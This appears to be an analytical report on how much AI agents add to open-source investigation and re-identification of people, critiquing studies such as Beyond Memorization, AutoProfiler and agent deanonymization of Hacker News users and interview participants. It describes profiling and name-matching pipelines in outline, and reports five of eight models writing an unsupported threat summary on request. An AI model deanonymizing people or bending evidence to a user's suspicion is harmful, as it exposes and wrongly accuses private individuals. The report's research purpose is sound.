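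But tools are only part of what makes a professional effective, and volunteers with the same subscriptions would still lack a professional's skill. A security consultant told Belghith and colleagues that websites' interfaces for outside software change so often that working by hand was more useful than using tools, and that investigators who rely on tools get faulty data. At least eight of the 14 experts thought newcomers paid too much attention to tools, and several wanted them to learn analysis instead.

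### What researchers have tested

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026), a survey submitted in July 2026, reviewed 74 studies and counted how many dealt mainly with each stage of investigative work. Some studies count towards more than one stage.

| Stage | Studies |
|---|---|
| Collection | 14 |
| Analysis | 12 |
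| Processing | 6 |
| Verification | 6 |
| Reporting | 5 |
| Enrichment, or adding context | 4 |
| Decision support | 4 |
| Human review | 4 |
| Dissemination | 2 |

Verification takes up much of an investigator's time, but only six of the studies cover it, less than half as many as cover collection. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, and AI may be better or worse at verification than the six studies suggest. Palmieri and colleagues also picked the studies by hand. Only 37 are core studies of AI in investigation or a related field, and 14 concern unrelated subjects such as surgery and quantum computing. With so few studies, a handful of overlooked papers could narrow the gap between verification and collection.

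The survey's conclusion about measurement depends less on exact counts. Palmieri and colleagues found no open benchmark that the field shares. Research groups tend to invent their own measures, which other groups don't adopt, so nobody can rank the systems. More than 20 of the studies name hallucination, where a model makes up false statements, as a concern, but only one measured how often it happened in the finished output of an open-source investigation system. The rate was 4% on a private collection of sources, and the system failed to complete 11% of its tasks.

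Performance also varies with the reading task. In a study of security-related Twitter posts, GPT-4 was very good at deciding whether a post was relevant, but chatbots did about 25% worse than specialised models at picking out names and identifiers. Investigators need those details most, because they connect one record to another.

Sources can be wrong before any AI reads them. Another study found misinformation in 9% of 1.96 million posts from 48 communities of open-source investigators. An agent that collects posts faster also collects misinformation faster, which gives investigators more to verify.

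None of the studies of agents tested whether human oversight works. In one experiment, ten professional threat hunters, who look for signs of hacking, accepted fake AI-written intelligence about as often as real intelligence. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is a reason to doubt the earlier cost examples' assumption that a $20 check reliably separates right answers from wrong ones. If checkers miss errors, an agent's answers are cheaper to produce but less trustworthy than those examples suggest.

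A user's suspicions can also distort the analysis. *Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs in OSINT Investigations* (Baloyi, Siphambili and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same file of evidence about an invented group. Many guessed that the group might be in Iceland because it had registered its website through a company there, but they conceded when asked that this could be wrong. The models also refused to agree that the group was extremist when the researchers told them that several analysts thought so. But when the researchers requested a summary presenting the group as an imminent threat, five of the eight models wrote one, even though the evidence didn't support it. Someone who already suspects the wrong woman of being Saltmarsh could get a fluent case against her in the same way. The study used only one case, and it had no human participants to show whether a person given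 the same instructions would have resisted better.

### Quizzes and real work

Palmieri and colleagues contrast two cybersecurity tests that give very different impressions of AI. On CyberMetric, a multiple-choice test, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 91%, while 30 human experts averaged 72%. The other test, *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), uses tasks from the daily work of threat analysts at a large technology company. These analysts decide which incoming articles deserve attention, search for more about each incident, and draft a report. The table shows how GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3-mini did on several of these tasks.

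| Task and measure | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing articles: relevant ones kept | 99% | 91% |
| Choosing articles: kept ones that were relevant | 36% | 40% |
| Priority scores that matched the analysts' | 57% | 55% |
| Technical traces of an attack: precision | 82% | 85% |
| Attack techniques: precision | 28% | 35% |
| Attack techniques: recall | 23% | 18% |

GPT-4o kept nearly every relevant article, but it also kept almost two irrelevant articles for each relevant one, and an analyst would have to read them all. It was good at copying technical traces such as file fingerprints, which appear in the text, but poor at working out which of the standard techniques the attackers had used, which often requires inference.

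A multiple-choice test removes much of this difficulty. It supplies the right answer alongside a few wrong ones, and someone has already decided that the question is worth asking. Picking which of four women writes as Saltmarsh would be far easier than finding her. The right person would also always be among the options (a match rate of 100%), so the test could not show how often an agent names someone when it should abstain.

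The models were also better at explaining how an attack happened than at describing who was behind it. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o's accuracy averaged 3.5 for the cause and 1.5 for the attacker. The attackers were mostly organised groups, so the attacker score is weak evidence of how well a model could identify the person behind a forum account.

These results don't prove that analysts are better than the models, because analysts wrote the answer key, so they score perfectly by definition. A model that matches an analyst's priority score 57% of the time looks weak if two analysts almost always agree, but quite good if they agree 60% of the time. CyberMetric did have a human baseline, but on a task that analysts rarely do, so neither test compares people and models on realistic work.

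The study also doesn't measure time saved. Analysts told the researchers that an incident typically takes them several hours. GPT-4o's search for further articles took about eight minutes per incident, but searching is only one part of the job. Both models are several generations behind the best models of late 2026, so the study is now more useful as a guide to designing tests than as a measure of what AI can do.

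The company's analysts also use an agent that checks its output against outside databases and takes corrections from experts. Chen, Feng and colleagues write that it raised the precision of the technical traces by 26 percentage points, but their detailed results show gains of only about two to five points. With GPT-4o, the agent's extra steps made this task take about four times as long. These figures all compare the agent with a bare model, so they don't measure what it adds for an analyst. The closest evidence is one expert's remark that the agent found an important fact the expert had missed despite reading several articles about the incident.

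### Products, police work and misuse

In September 2026 Clearview was testing a tool that does more than face search. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes how it could follow a face match with automated research on the person's online identity, background and associates. The results could include possible addresses, employers, aliases and social media accounts, according to Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*. The prototype is evidence that a company wants to sell such a tool, but showing uplift would require comparing officers who have it with officers who have only the face match and their usual databases.

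Constantin (2026), in *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement*, summarises a WIRED magazine investigation into a tool from Flock, a company known for its licence-plate cameras. Police can use the tool to search for people by their movements, without a plate, a name or even a crime. No investigator could do this by hand. The gain over manual searching may be very large, but the articles do not measure it. The tool also depends on Flock's own network of cameras, so it offers little evidence of what an agent adds when it has only public sources.

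In the police sting that Bot Mutiny describes, the investigator's undercover dating profile had an AI-generated photograph, and the police used a face search that relies on AI to match images. The affidavit shows that the police used these tools and made an arrest, but it can't show whether they would have identified the man just as quickly from his phone number alone. Cases like this reach the news because they end in an arrest, so collecting more of them would not reveal how often the same tools fail.

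Palmieri and colleagues do claim uplift. In a demonstration of their framework, an agent searches for missing people, and they write that it improved coverage, accuracy and speed over ordinary methods. This is the right kind of comparison, but the agent's designers ran this proof of concept themselves, so an outside group needs to repeat it. In the July 2026 survey, much the same team criticises research on agents in general for relying on private sets of tasks and harmless conditions.

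Some police and military users cannot send case details to an outside company, so they have to run a model on their own computers. The survey found that an open model came within four points of GPT-4 on the simple task of recognising relevant posts. But a measurement made with the best commercial model could overstate how much these users would gain on harder work.

AI developers can observe misuse directly when someone asks their models to profile a critic or track down a former partner. A developer's report of such a case would show that people try this, and perhaps how often. It would not show uplift, because the developer can't tell whether the user would have succeeded with a search engine and a data broker, and may not know whether the model's answer was correct. Someone who downloads a model and runs it privately would not appear in the developer's records.

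## Tests in which people do the inferring

Measuring what a user could have done without a model requires giving people the task and counting what they get right. The oldest exercises of this kind are intruder tests, in which people try to re-identify individuals in data meant to be anonymous. Data owners run these tests to decide whether a release is safe, not to provide baselines for AI, but they are among the few records of how long re-identification takes people and how often they get it wrong.

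### The motivated intruder

British officials took up intruder testing after a government department lost a court case for lack of evidence. In 2005 the ProLife Alliance, a campaign group, asked the Department of Health for statistics on abortions for certain abnormalities. The department withheld counts from one to nine because it feared they could reveal facts about individuals. In 2011 the High Court concluded that the figures were not personal data. According to *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013), the department lost because it failed to produce practical evidence that anyone could re-identify the people concerned.

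The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, recommended a "motivated intruder" test in 2012. The intruder started without prior knowledge, took all reasonable steps and was reasonably competent, but had no specialist hacking skills. The ICO's current guidance, *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, again assumes a reasonably competent person who can use resources such as the internet, libraries and public documents. The intruder may also question people who know the target, or advertise for such people to come forward. Examples of intruders include stalkers, estranged partners and investigative journalists. Under the guidance, organisations should also consider intruders who have specialist equipment or are willing to break the law if the data is valuable.

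The test applies a phrase from recital 26 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an EU law whose wording the UK kept. Deciding whether a person is identifiable requires considering all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, taking into account the cost, the time needed and the available technology. A dataset can therefore be anonymous one year and personal data the next, even if its entries stay the same, because searching has become cheaper. The ICO similarly tells organisations to give a method more weight as it becomes more feasible and cost-effective. In the terms used earlier, identifiability in law depends on how high the cost-success curve has risen at a price somebody would plausibly pay.

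The ICO requires "a degree of certainty" that information is about one person and not another, and doesn't treat an educated guess as a disclosure even when it is correct. This standard is sensible for deciding what to publish, but it leaves out the harm to a stranger whom a careless searcher wrongly identifies as Saltmarsh.

### Eighteen people and the census

Before publishing tables from the 2011 census, the UK's Office for National Statistics asked 18 people to try to identify individuals from them. The tables count, for example, the people of a given age, sex and marital status in an area that might have only 100 residents. If a count was one, someone might recognise that person as a neighbour. The office had swapped some households between areas so that nobody could be sure of such an identification.

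The recruits were staff, plus one outside contractor, because the unpublished data required security clearance. Each spent about three and a half hours on a selection of 89 tables for a local area, with a second laptop for searching the internet and up to £50 for paid websites. They recorded whom they had found and how confident they were. Tudor and colleagues then compared each claim with an image of the original census form, which is an unusually good check because it doesn't depend on the intruders' own judgement.

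The intruders made more than 50 claims in total, though two of them made none. The published breakdowns imply that about 45% of the claims were correct. The intruders' confidence in a claim was only a rough guide to whether it was correct.

| How sure the intruder was | Claims that were correct |
|---|---|
| At least 80% | 47% |
| From 60% to just under 80% | 67% |
| From 40% to just under 60% | 38% |
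| From 20% to just under 40% | 11% |
| Under 20% | None |

People who felt certain were wrong slightly more often than right. There were few claims at each confidence level, so the dip in accuracy in the top row may be chance, but a rule of naming someone only when certain wouldn't have protected many innocent people here. Claims about the intruder or the intruder's family were correct 61% of the time, and claims about neighbours 36% of the time. Some people picked the wrong entry for themselves, often because they had forgotten what they wrote on the form.

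The 18 sessions add up to about 63 hours, or less than three hours per correct claim. We can infer little from this about how long it takes to identify a stranger, because every claim but one concerned somebody the intruder already knew. The exception started from information on the internet and was wrong. Other intruders also started from the internet, but gave up when they couldn't match what they had found to a small count. Tudor and colleagues conclude that identifying anyone in the tables without personal knowledge is virtually impossible. Their intruders did understand census data better than most of the public, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from single afternoons, because a stalker would have more time.

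### Five hundred patients and 145 hours

A later exercise did not rely on personal knowledge. Drug manufacturers must anonymise their clinical trial reports before European and Canadian regulators publish them. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* (Branson, Good and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of one such report, on an eye drop for diabetic patients who had undergone cataract surgery. An independent team spent 170 hours, including 25 on project management, trying to identify the 500 patients in the United States through routes such as freedom-of-information requests, hospital records, death records and social media.

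The team found six suspected matches, or one for every 24 hours of searching, and had low confidence in all of them. Nobody could confirm them, because the drug's manufacturer never learns the patients' names. In the earlier exercises that Branson and colleagues reviewed, 23% of suspected matches proved correct. At that rate, the expected number of correct matches among the six is 1.4. But the team gave four of its matches the lowest confidence score, at which none of the census claims was right, and the other two the next lowest, at which 11% were. At those rates, the expected number is about 0.2. Even at the 23% rate, the team searched for around 100 hours for each patient it correctly identified, and it may well have identified nobody.

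In one of the older tests in the review, intruders tried to match records from the UK's Labour Force Survey to people. When they used information from the web, 6 of 50 suspected matches were correct, compared with 14 of 50 when they used commercial data. The numbers are small, but precision more than doubled without any AI, which is another reason to include commercial data in a human baseline.

### Should the intruder have an agent?

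The ICO already includes "generative AI chatbot tools" in its list of obvious sources, alongside church records and genealogy websites. The list doesn't distinguish chatbots from agents, although the difference matters for a standard that depends on time and cost. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per profile to run their agent, which a reasonably competent person can afford, so by the ICO's reasoning about cost, organisations should count agents among the means likely to be used.

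Guidance from the statistics office suggests that an intruder spend a few hours on each record. The clinical-trial team spent 145 hours on 500 patients, or about 17 minutes each. Three hours each would have taken 1,500 hours, which few sponsors would pay for. An agent could search thoroughly for every patient, so a dataset that passes a small human team's test may have passed partly because the budget limited the search.

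But an agent can't recover details that the anonymisers removed. The investigators discarded most of their leads from social media because they couldn't tie the person to the trial, or because the report contained too little to single the person out. A faster search of the same report might produce more doubtful matches. In the census test, nearly every claim relied on already knowing the person, and an agent has such knowledge only if its user supplies it. Agents may therefore add little risk for well-protected tables, but they probably add much more for prose such as Saltmarsh's posts, which still mention the ferry and the honey show.

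On balance, the standard should assume a person using an agent. An estranged partner has the kind of personal knowledge that made the census claims possible, and an agent could carry out the long search that the clinical-trial team didn't have the resources for. A test of an agent alone would miss that combination. Testers would also need to record the model and its price, and repeat the test as both change. The ICO already tells organisations to reassess the risk as technology develops, and its guidance is under review because of a 2025 change in the law.

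### Guessing facts from forum posts

Intruder tests usually start from tables and records, but *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) used ordinary writing. It became the best-known comparison of people and language models at attribute inference. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

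The data consisted of 5,814 comments from 520 randomly chosen Reddit profiles, dating from 2012 to early 2016. Two of the researchers read the comments and recorded whatever they could infer about eight attributes, including age, location, occupation and income. They also rated how certain they were and how hard each inference was. Unlike the models, they could see which forum a comment came from, and 51 of their labels depended on this. They could also search the web, though Staab and colleagues say in one place that searches were limited to the hardest cases and in another that they were unlimited.

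On the 1,066 labels that the researchers were at least quite certain of, GPT-4's first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. An agent that can check each guess against other sources might benefit from the higher top-three accuracy, but someone who acts on the first guess would not. Accuracy ranged from 98% for sex to 63% for income. After a commercial tool removed places, dates and names from the comments, GPT-4 still inferred 55% of the locations, down from 86%. Deleting obvious identifiers therefore protects prose much less than the statistics office's methods protected its tables.

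The study's most quoted results are that GPT-4 was 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper than people. Two people did the labelling over seven days, each working about eight hours a day, for a total of about 112 hours. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes, but the speed ratio depends heavily on how many profiles it works on at once, which in this study was eight.

| How GPT-4 runs | Time for 520 profiles | Speed ratio to 112 hours |
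|---|---|---|
| One profile at a time (estimated) | 3.7 hours | 31 |
| Eight at once, as in the study | 27.5 minutes | 244 |
| All at once, with no limit on requests | 20 seconds | about 20,000 |

The last row uses the longest time that Staab and colleagues observed for a single profile. Hiring eight or more people would shorten the human time in the same way. The ratio therefore compares hours of human labour with minutes of elapsed time, and it depends more on how many requests OpenAI allowed than on how quickly the model reads.

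Cost is a sounder measure because hiring more people at once doesn't reduce the bill. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the labelling cost about $2,250, or $4.30 per profile. GPT-4 cost $20, or four cents per profile. A wage of $100 would raise the ratio from about 110 to about 560. The human hours also include scoring certainty and hardness, which an attacker wouldn't bother with. The ratio applies to drawing up a profile and not to a whole investigation, since $4.30 buys 13 minutes of reading and the search in the earlier example cost $280.

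### When the same people write the answer key

A deeper problem with the accuracy figures is that the researchers' labels served as ground truth, since Reddit users don't publish their true age and income next to their comments. The same labels also served as the human baseline, so people scored 100% by definition, as the analysts did in *CyberThreat-Eval*. GPT-4 lost a point whenever it was right and the labeller was wrong, and gained one when both mistook the same joke or lie for fact.

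A score of 85.5% could therefore come from a model that is better than the labellers or from one that is much worse, as the two invented cases below show.

| | Better model | Worse model |
|---|---|---|
| Person and model both right | 85.5% | 75% |
| Only the person right | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| Only the model right | 9.5% | 0% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 0% | 10.5% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 0.5% | 0% |
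| **Model's measured score** | **85.5%** | **85.5%** |
| Person's true accuracy | 90% | 89.5% |
| Model's true accuracy | 95% | 75% |

Staab and colleagues checked how reliable the labels were by having both researchers label about a quarter of the data. The two agreed on 222 of the 246 attributes of which both were fairly certain, and only seven of the disagreements were serious. GPT-4's score rose to 92.7% on the 222 agreed labels, so some of its apparent errors were probably mistakes or vagueness in the labels, though the agreed cases may also have been easier. Agreement also doesn't rule out shared mistakes, since both researchers may have taken the same sarcastic comment literally.

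The problem gets worse as models improve. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores about 90%, and the test can no longer distinguish it from a model that makes the same mistakes as the labellers. Models are now far stronger than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so an answer key of this kind would be a poor way to measure how far they exceed people.

### Invented people with known answers

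One solution is to use invented people. For *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 generate 300 profiles, each with an age, job, birthplace and other attributes. Language models then wrote comments as these people in simulated Reddit discussions, with instructions to reflect the profile without stating it. The resulting dataset, SynthPAI, contains 7,823 comments. Forty volunteers who tried to tell them from real Reddit comments were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

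Because the profiles came first, the researchers could check human inferences against them rather than against other human inferences. The human labels matched the profiles 83% of the time. This is one of the few estimates of how often careful readers are right, and it suggests that treating human labels as the truth is risky. However, the labeller reviewed and corrected tags that GPT-4 had proposed, so 83% is closer to the score of a person with AI help than to that of an unaided person. Invented characters may also be easier or harder to make inferences about than real people.

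GPT-4 scored 76% on the finished dataset, seven points below the human score, but the two scores aren't comparable. To make that dataset, Yukhymenko and colleagues removed every case in which the human label didn't match the profile. This raises the human score on what remains to 100% and deletes the only cases in which a model could have done better. The filtering is reasonable quality control for a benchmark that ranks models, but it brings back much of the original flaw when models are compared with people. A fair comparison would keep all the known attributes, ask people who haven't seen a model's answers to infer them, and score both sides against the profiles.

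Language models wrote the comments as well, which could favour other language models. If a model writes a nurse as a stereotype, another model trained on similar text may recognise the stereotype more easily than a real nurse. Yukhymenko and colleagues found little sign of a large distortion. All 18 models they tested ranked in roughly the same order as on real data and scored about 10% lower.

### An agent that compiles the profile

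In the work above, the model received a set of comments and answered fixed questions in one pass. AutoProfiler, the system described in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), collects a user's posts itself and decides which personal facts to look for. Its four agents divide the work of planning, retrieving posts, extracting facts and reconciling contradictions. The paper appeared in July 2026 in the findings of ACL, a leading language technology conference.

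The researchers ran the system with GPT-4 on 250 very active Reddit users, and it inferred an average of 86 facts about each. To check for errors, two of the researchers judged a sample of 1,000 inferences. They accepted every inference that the system had rated at least four out of five for confidence, and these made up 98% of the total. But the Reddit data has no ground truth, so the judges could tell only whether a fact followed from the posts, not whether it was true of the person. They also saw the system's answers, and checking an answer is easier than producing one. The check did not measure how many facts the system missed.

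A second dataset contained Twitter posts by 100 celebrities, 20 privacy researchers and 100 doctoral students, from which a commercial tool had removed names, places and numbers. For the researchers and students, Du and colleagues checked the inferences against academic homepages and professional profiles, which tested more directly whether they were true. With GPT-4, 88% of the inferences about researchers and 90% of those about students were correct. With the newer GPT-5, the figures were 90% and 91%. These scores are high, but lower than the near-perfect ones on Reddit. The texts differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but part of the gap may be because some plausible inferences are false.

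For the celebrities, the researchers also asked GPT-4 to name the person from the inferred facts. Profiles from the full system led to the right name 92% of the time with GPT-4 and 95% with GPT-5. Profiles from the extracting agent alone did so 72% and 75% of the time. The other three agents therefore added 20 percentage points, compared with 3 for the newer model. Celebrities are easier to name than a private person, such as a hospital pharmacist who keeps bees, because GPT-4 only had to consider famous people and its training data covered all of the celebrities.

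Du and colleagues report that AutoProfiler is 120 times faster and 50 times cheaper than a person. It took 30 seconds and $0.59 per user, against "roughly one hour" for a human. The 50-fold saving implies a wage of about $30 an hour. Both ratios are proportional to the time a person takes, so if a practised profiler needed 20 minutes, they would fall to 40 and 17. The ratios also don't account for how many facts the person would get right in that time. The real saving could be larger if people miss facts that the system finds, or smaller if its output needs checking.

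### Photographs

Photographs avoid the answer-key problem because their recorded coordinates give the location without relying on a labeller's judgement. A researcher can ask people and models to locate the same photograph and measure each guess's error in kilometres. Some of the material comes from GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out their location from street-level pictures. *Where on Earth?* (2025), a benchmark for models that read both images and text, adds verified clues written by people and assesses a model's reasoning as well as its answer.

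Such clues help check whether a model noticed a road sign or merely guessed well, but measuring human performance requires people to guess at the same pictures with the same search tools and time. The choice of people matters as much as it does for text. A champion GeoGuessr player has spent years learning what bollards look like in different countries, and a model that loses to one could still be a lot of help to a stalker who has never played. As tests move to agents that work interactively, as in *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), researchers who want a human comparison will also have to allow people and agents the same number of steps.

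### From attributes to a name

None of these accuracy figures measures how often users were deanonymized. Du and colleagues tried to find real names only in a small case study, in which they compared the ten Reddit users whose profiles looked most identifying with profiles on LinkedIn. They narrowed each user to fewer than five candidates, and one user to a single candidate who matched on location, occupation, education and gender. That candidate's age and language were also consistent, but without ground truth the match is well supported rather than confirmed. The ten were also the easiest cases among 250 unusually active users.

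A searcher who matches on several attributes needs all of them to be right, because one wrong attribute, such as occupation, will exclude the person they are looking for. In the 2023 Reddit study, GPT-4's accuracy was 86% for location, 72% for occupation, 68% for education and 98% for sex. If the errors are independent, it gets all four right for only 41% of people, even when their posts contain the necessary clues.

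Some correct answers also help far more than others. Suppose a model infers that Saltmarsh's owner is a married woman in her forties with a degree, living in a city of 500,000 adults. Even if all of this is true, it could fit several thousand women. If the model also infers that she works in a hospital pharmacy, as perhaps 100 people in the city do, only a handful remain. An average accuracy score gives her sex and her job the same weight, although her job rules out nearly all the candidates and her sex only about half.

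## Agents identifying people on the open web

An agent with a search tool can try to identify a stranger from their posts without being given a list of candidates. In 2026, several research teams measured how often this works. They did not ask people to try the same targets, so their results give the agent's success rate, $S_A$, but no human rate to compare it with.

### Hacker News users without their names

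The main open-web test by Lermen and colleagues used 338 people who post on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. All had linked to their LinkedIn profiles in their public bios, so the researchers could check the agent's answers. A language model summarised each person's posts into a profile of their career, interests and circumstances. The researchers then had names, personal websites, usernames and other directly identifying details removed. The agent used the edited profile to search the web for the person's name. The researchers also tested the agent on two smaller groups from Reddit.

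| Targets | Number | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 67% | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users discussing careers | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 25% | 90% |

The Hacker News counts add up to 337 instead of 338, which is too small a gap to matter.

Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so a correct name on Hacker News cost between $1.50 and $6 before any checking. Someone paid $20 an hour would have to find a correct name every 18 minutes to match the $6 figure. That pace may be possible because the Hacker News users left far more information to work with than the targets in the clinical-trial test, where a team needed 24 hours for each *suspected* match.

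The academics had usernames that gave away their real names, and the career group had posted their LinkedIn pages to get advice on their résumés. After the editing, many of the career group's comments were about software in general and mentioned no employer or project, which Lermen and colleagues think explains the low recall. The Reddit precision figures are rough, because 13 correct names out of 18 is compatible with a true precision of about 49% to 88%. The spread in recall is harder to attribute to chance. The same agent found two-thirds of one group and a quarter of another, so a single rate for "deanonymization by agents" would mean little.

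Each test also yields only one combination of precision and recall. So Lermen and colleagues could not measure how many people the agent would identify if 99% of its identifications had to be correct, although they could for the staged matching pipeline they built for larger datasets.

### Targets who had already named themselves

Someone who links an account to a LinkedIn profile has no reason to hide their identity in their posts, so they may mention their employer, a talk they gave or the people they work with. Even after the link is deleted, their posts may contain more identifying details than those of someone who was trying to stay anonymous.

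The editing rules removed anything that would lead a searcher directly to the account's owner, but left much of this material in place, including universities, local businesses and the names of colleagues. Colleagues' names were kept because a search for one finds the colleague, not the owner. Each of these details fits many people, but several together may fit only one. Saltmarsh's owner has never named her hospital, but she probably would have if she had linked her account to her professional profile, and the editing rules would have kept the name. Lermen and colleagues themselves write that the edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

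Every target also had a public professional page for the agent to find, so the match rate was 100%, the best case for precision.

A search might even have returned the original account, which linked to the answer. Wen and Li (2026) based the synthetic interviews in *AgentDoxx* on real people they had found on a forum, and they excluded that forum from the search results to prevent this kind of leak. Lermen and colleagues don't mention excluding Hacker News results. Their agent worked from a summary, so it had no original sentences to search for, which makes a leak less likely but doesn't rule it out.

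Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high for these reasons, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other accounts, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often on an average profile. Their own results cast some doubt on this, because the rate varied even among groups who had all named themselves. The agent named the wrong person for 7% of the Hacker News users, 20% of the academics and 3% of the career group. Even if the rate stayed the same, precision would fall if the agent identified fewer people correctly. If it still named the wrong person for 7% of targets but found only 10% of them, its precision would drop from 90% to 57%.

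Easy targets could bias a measurement of uplift in either direction, because they raise the agent's success rate but would also raise a person's. If an ordinary searcher could identify most of these Hacker News users in ten minutes, the agent would add little here. It might add much more on careful writers, whom people rarely find, or it might fail on them as badly as people do. Only a test with both people and agents could distinguish these cases.

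### Six, nine and forty-three matches

One dataset avoids part of this bias. On 4 December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI at work. The participants were 125 scientists, 125 people in creative jobs and 1,000 others. Anthropic had redacted some identifying details, and the participants had not publicly linked themselves to their transcripts.

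The participants were also not clearly trying to stay anonymous. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded to a warning about the data by saying participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying information if they wanted anonymity. But the script for the general workforce also promised that nothing they said would be "personally attributed" to them, so some may have felt safer than they were. The scientists' interviews are also unusually revealing because they included questions that few forum users ever face. The interviewer began by asking each scientist to describe a recent research project from first idea to final result, then drew out more detail with follow-up questions.

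Li looked only at the scientists. A language model picked out the 24 transcripts that mentioned at least one published work, and an agent searched for publications that matched each description and rated its confidence in every candidate. Li repeated the search until no new candidates received the top rating. Seven transcripts had a top-rated candidate. Li compared these transcripts with the publications and accepted six matches, rejecting the seventh because the project described was probably still under review. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents, but repeating the search multiplies the time and cost.

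Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on transcripts of 33 scientists talking about their past research. It named 11 people, and the researchers accepted nine of those identifications. They rejected the other two because details in the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. The remaining 22 cases were refusals or abstentions, which the paper counts together. The agent abstains when the evidence is weak but refuses because of the model's safety training, so a more compliant model might have named more people from the same transcripts.

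Wen and Li later went through all 1,250 interviews. In the first pass, their agent reported a candidate with high confidence for 124 transcripts. The candidate was a named person for 61 of these, Anthropic's dataset for 60, and a business for three. A second attempt at the 60 transcripts that had led to the dataset produced 11 more names. Wen and Li then ran the agent up to four times on each transcript with a name, and accepted the match only if the same person came up in at least three runs, at least twice with high confidence. Forty-two transcripts passed, as did one more from a less direct style of search, for a total of 43.

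| Study | Matches | Share of transcripts searched | Share of all 125 scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 6 | 25% of 24 | 4.8% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 9 | 27% of 33 | 7.2% |
| Wen and Li | 43 | 3.4% of 1,250 | Not reported |

### Choosing the denominator

The percentages alone don't show that the first two agents were equally good or that the third was far worse. Lermen and colleagues found 50% more matches than Li, but they also searched more transcripts (33, compared with Li's 24), so the two rates are almost the same. With the same matches but the denominators swapped, Li's rate would have been 18% and theirs 38%. The denominators differ because the two teams started from the same 125 people but used slightly different rules to decide who had talked about their research.

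Wen and Li's 3.4% rate is low mainly because most of their transcripts come from people who don't publish their work. They found a higher rate among scientists than in the general workforce, and only three matches among the 125 creative workers. They also used a small, cheap model, so the low rate is not evidence that agents got worse during 2026.

The appropriate denominator depends on whose position is being considered. An organisation deciding whether to publish interviews should count everyone who took part, because it is responsible for all of them. For a scientist who discussed a published paper, the 25% is more relevant. An attacker who wants any embarrassing transcript, no matter whose, can cheaply pick out the promising ones before paying for a search, so their success rate is also closer to 25%. Lermen and colleagues use two denominators, both correctly. Their paper gives the result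 as at least 9 of 125 in its introduction and as 9 of 33 in its results, while a post about the paper gives only 9 of 125.

None of these rates is recall in the strict sense, because nobody knows how many of the participants could have been found. A scientist whose only project is unpublished, for example, may be impossible for any agent to identify from the web. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) therefore decline to report a rate in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They ran another agent on the scientists' interviews and, like Li, confirmed six identities, but they can't tell whether these are the same six people because neither team has disclosed names. In another experiment, they chose 40 old web-search histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or unusual interests, and corroborated 10 identities that their agent led them to. That would be 25%, the same rate as in Li's study,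 but it would be almost no guide to ordinary search histories, because the researchers picked these 40 for being revealing. Ko and colleagues say that such cases can show that identification happens, but not how often.

The numerator also depends on what counts as a success. Li counted a success when the agent found the right publication. A thesis has one author, so finding it identifies the interviewee, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, also searched all 1,250 interviews and counted 53 cases that led to one individual or a small set of people, such as a paper's authors, compared with 43 in *AgentDoxx*. The searches differed too, so the looser definition may not explain all ten extra cases, but the higher figure does not measure how many people an agent *named*.

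### Matches that nobody can confirm

The researchers had no answer key for the interviews, so they judged the matches by reading. Lermen and colleagues found 82% of the agent's 11 names convincing, and they report that share as its precision. They say they cannot fully verify their own matches or Li's.

Let $P$ be the true precision, $s$ the share of correct matches that a checker accepts and $e$ the share of wrong matches that the checker accepts. The precision that the checker reports is then

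$$\hat{P} = sP + e(1-P)$$

A checker who accepts every correct match can arrive at 82% in very different situations, as these invented cases show.

| True precision | Wrong matches accepted | Reported precision |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 82% |
| 60% | 55% | 82% |
| 40% | 70% | 82% |

Checkers could accept a large share of wrong matches, because the agent has already chosen the person who best fits the transcript, and checking that fit again mostly reuses the same evidence. If two colleagues with similar careers work on the same narrow topic and only one has a detailed web page, the agent will probably name that one, and the page will look like confirmation even if the interviewee was the other colleague. Li's matches are better protected against this mistake than most, because Li compared procedures, timelines and team composition in detail, and few papers would agree with a transcript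 on all three. Checkers can also reject a correct match because the interviewee misremembered a date.

With only 11 names, one or two misjudged matches would change the precision noticeably. It would be 64% if two of the nine accepted matches were wrong, and 91% if one of the two rejected matches was right.

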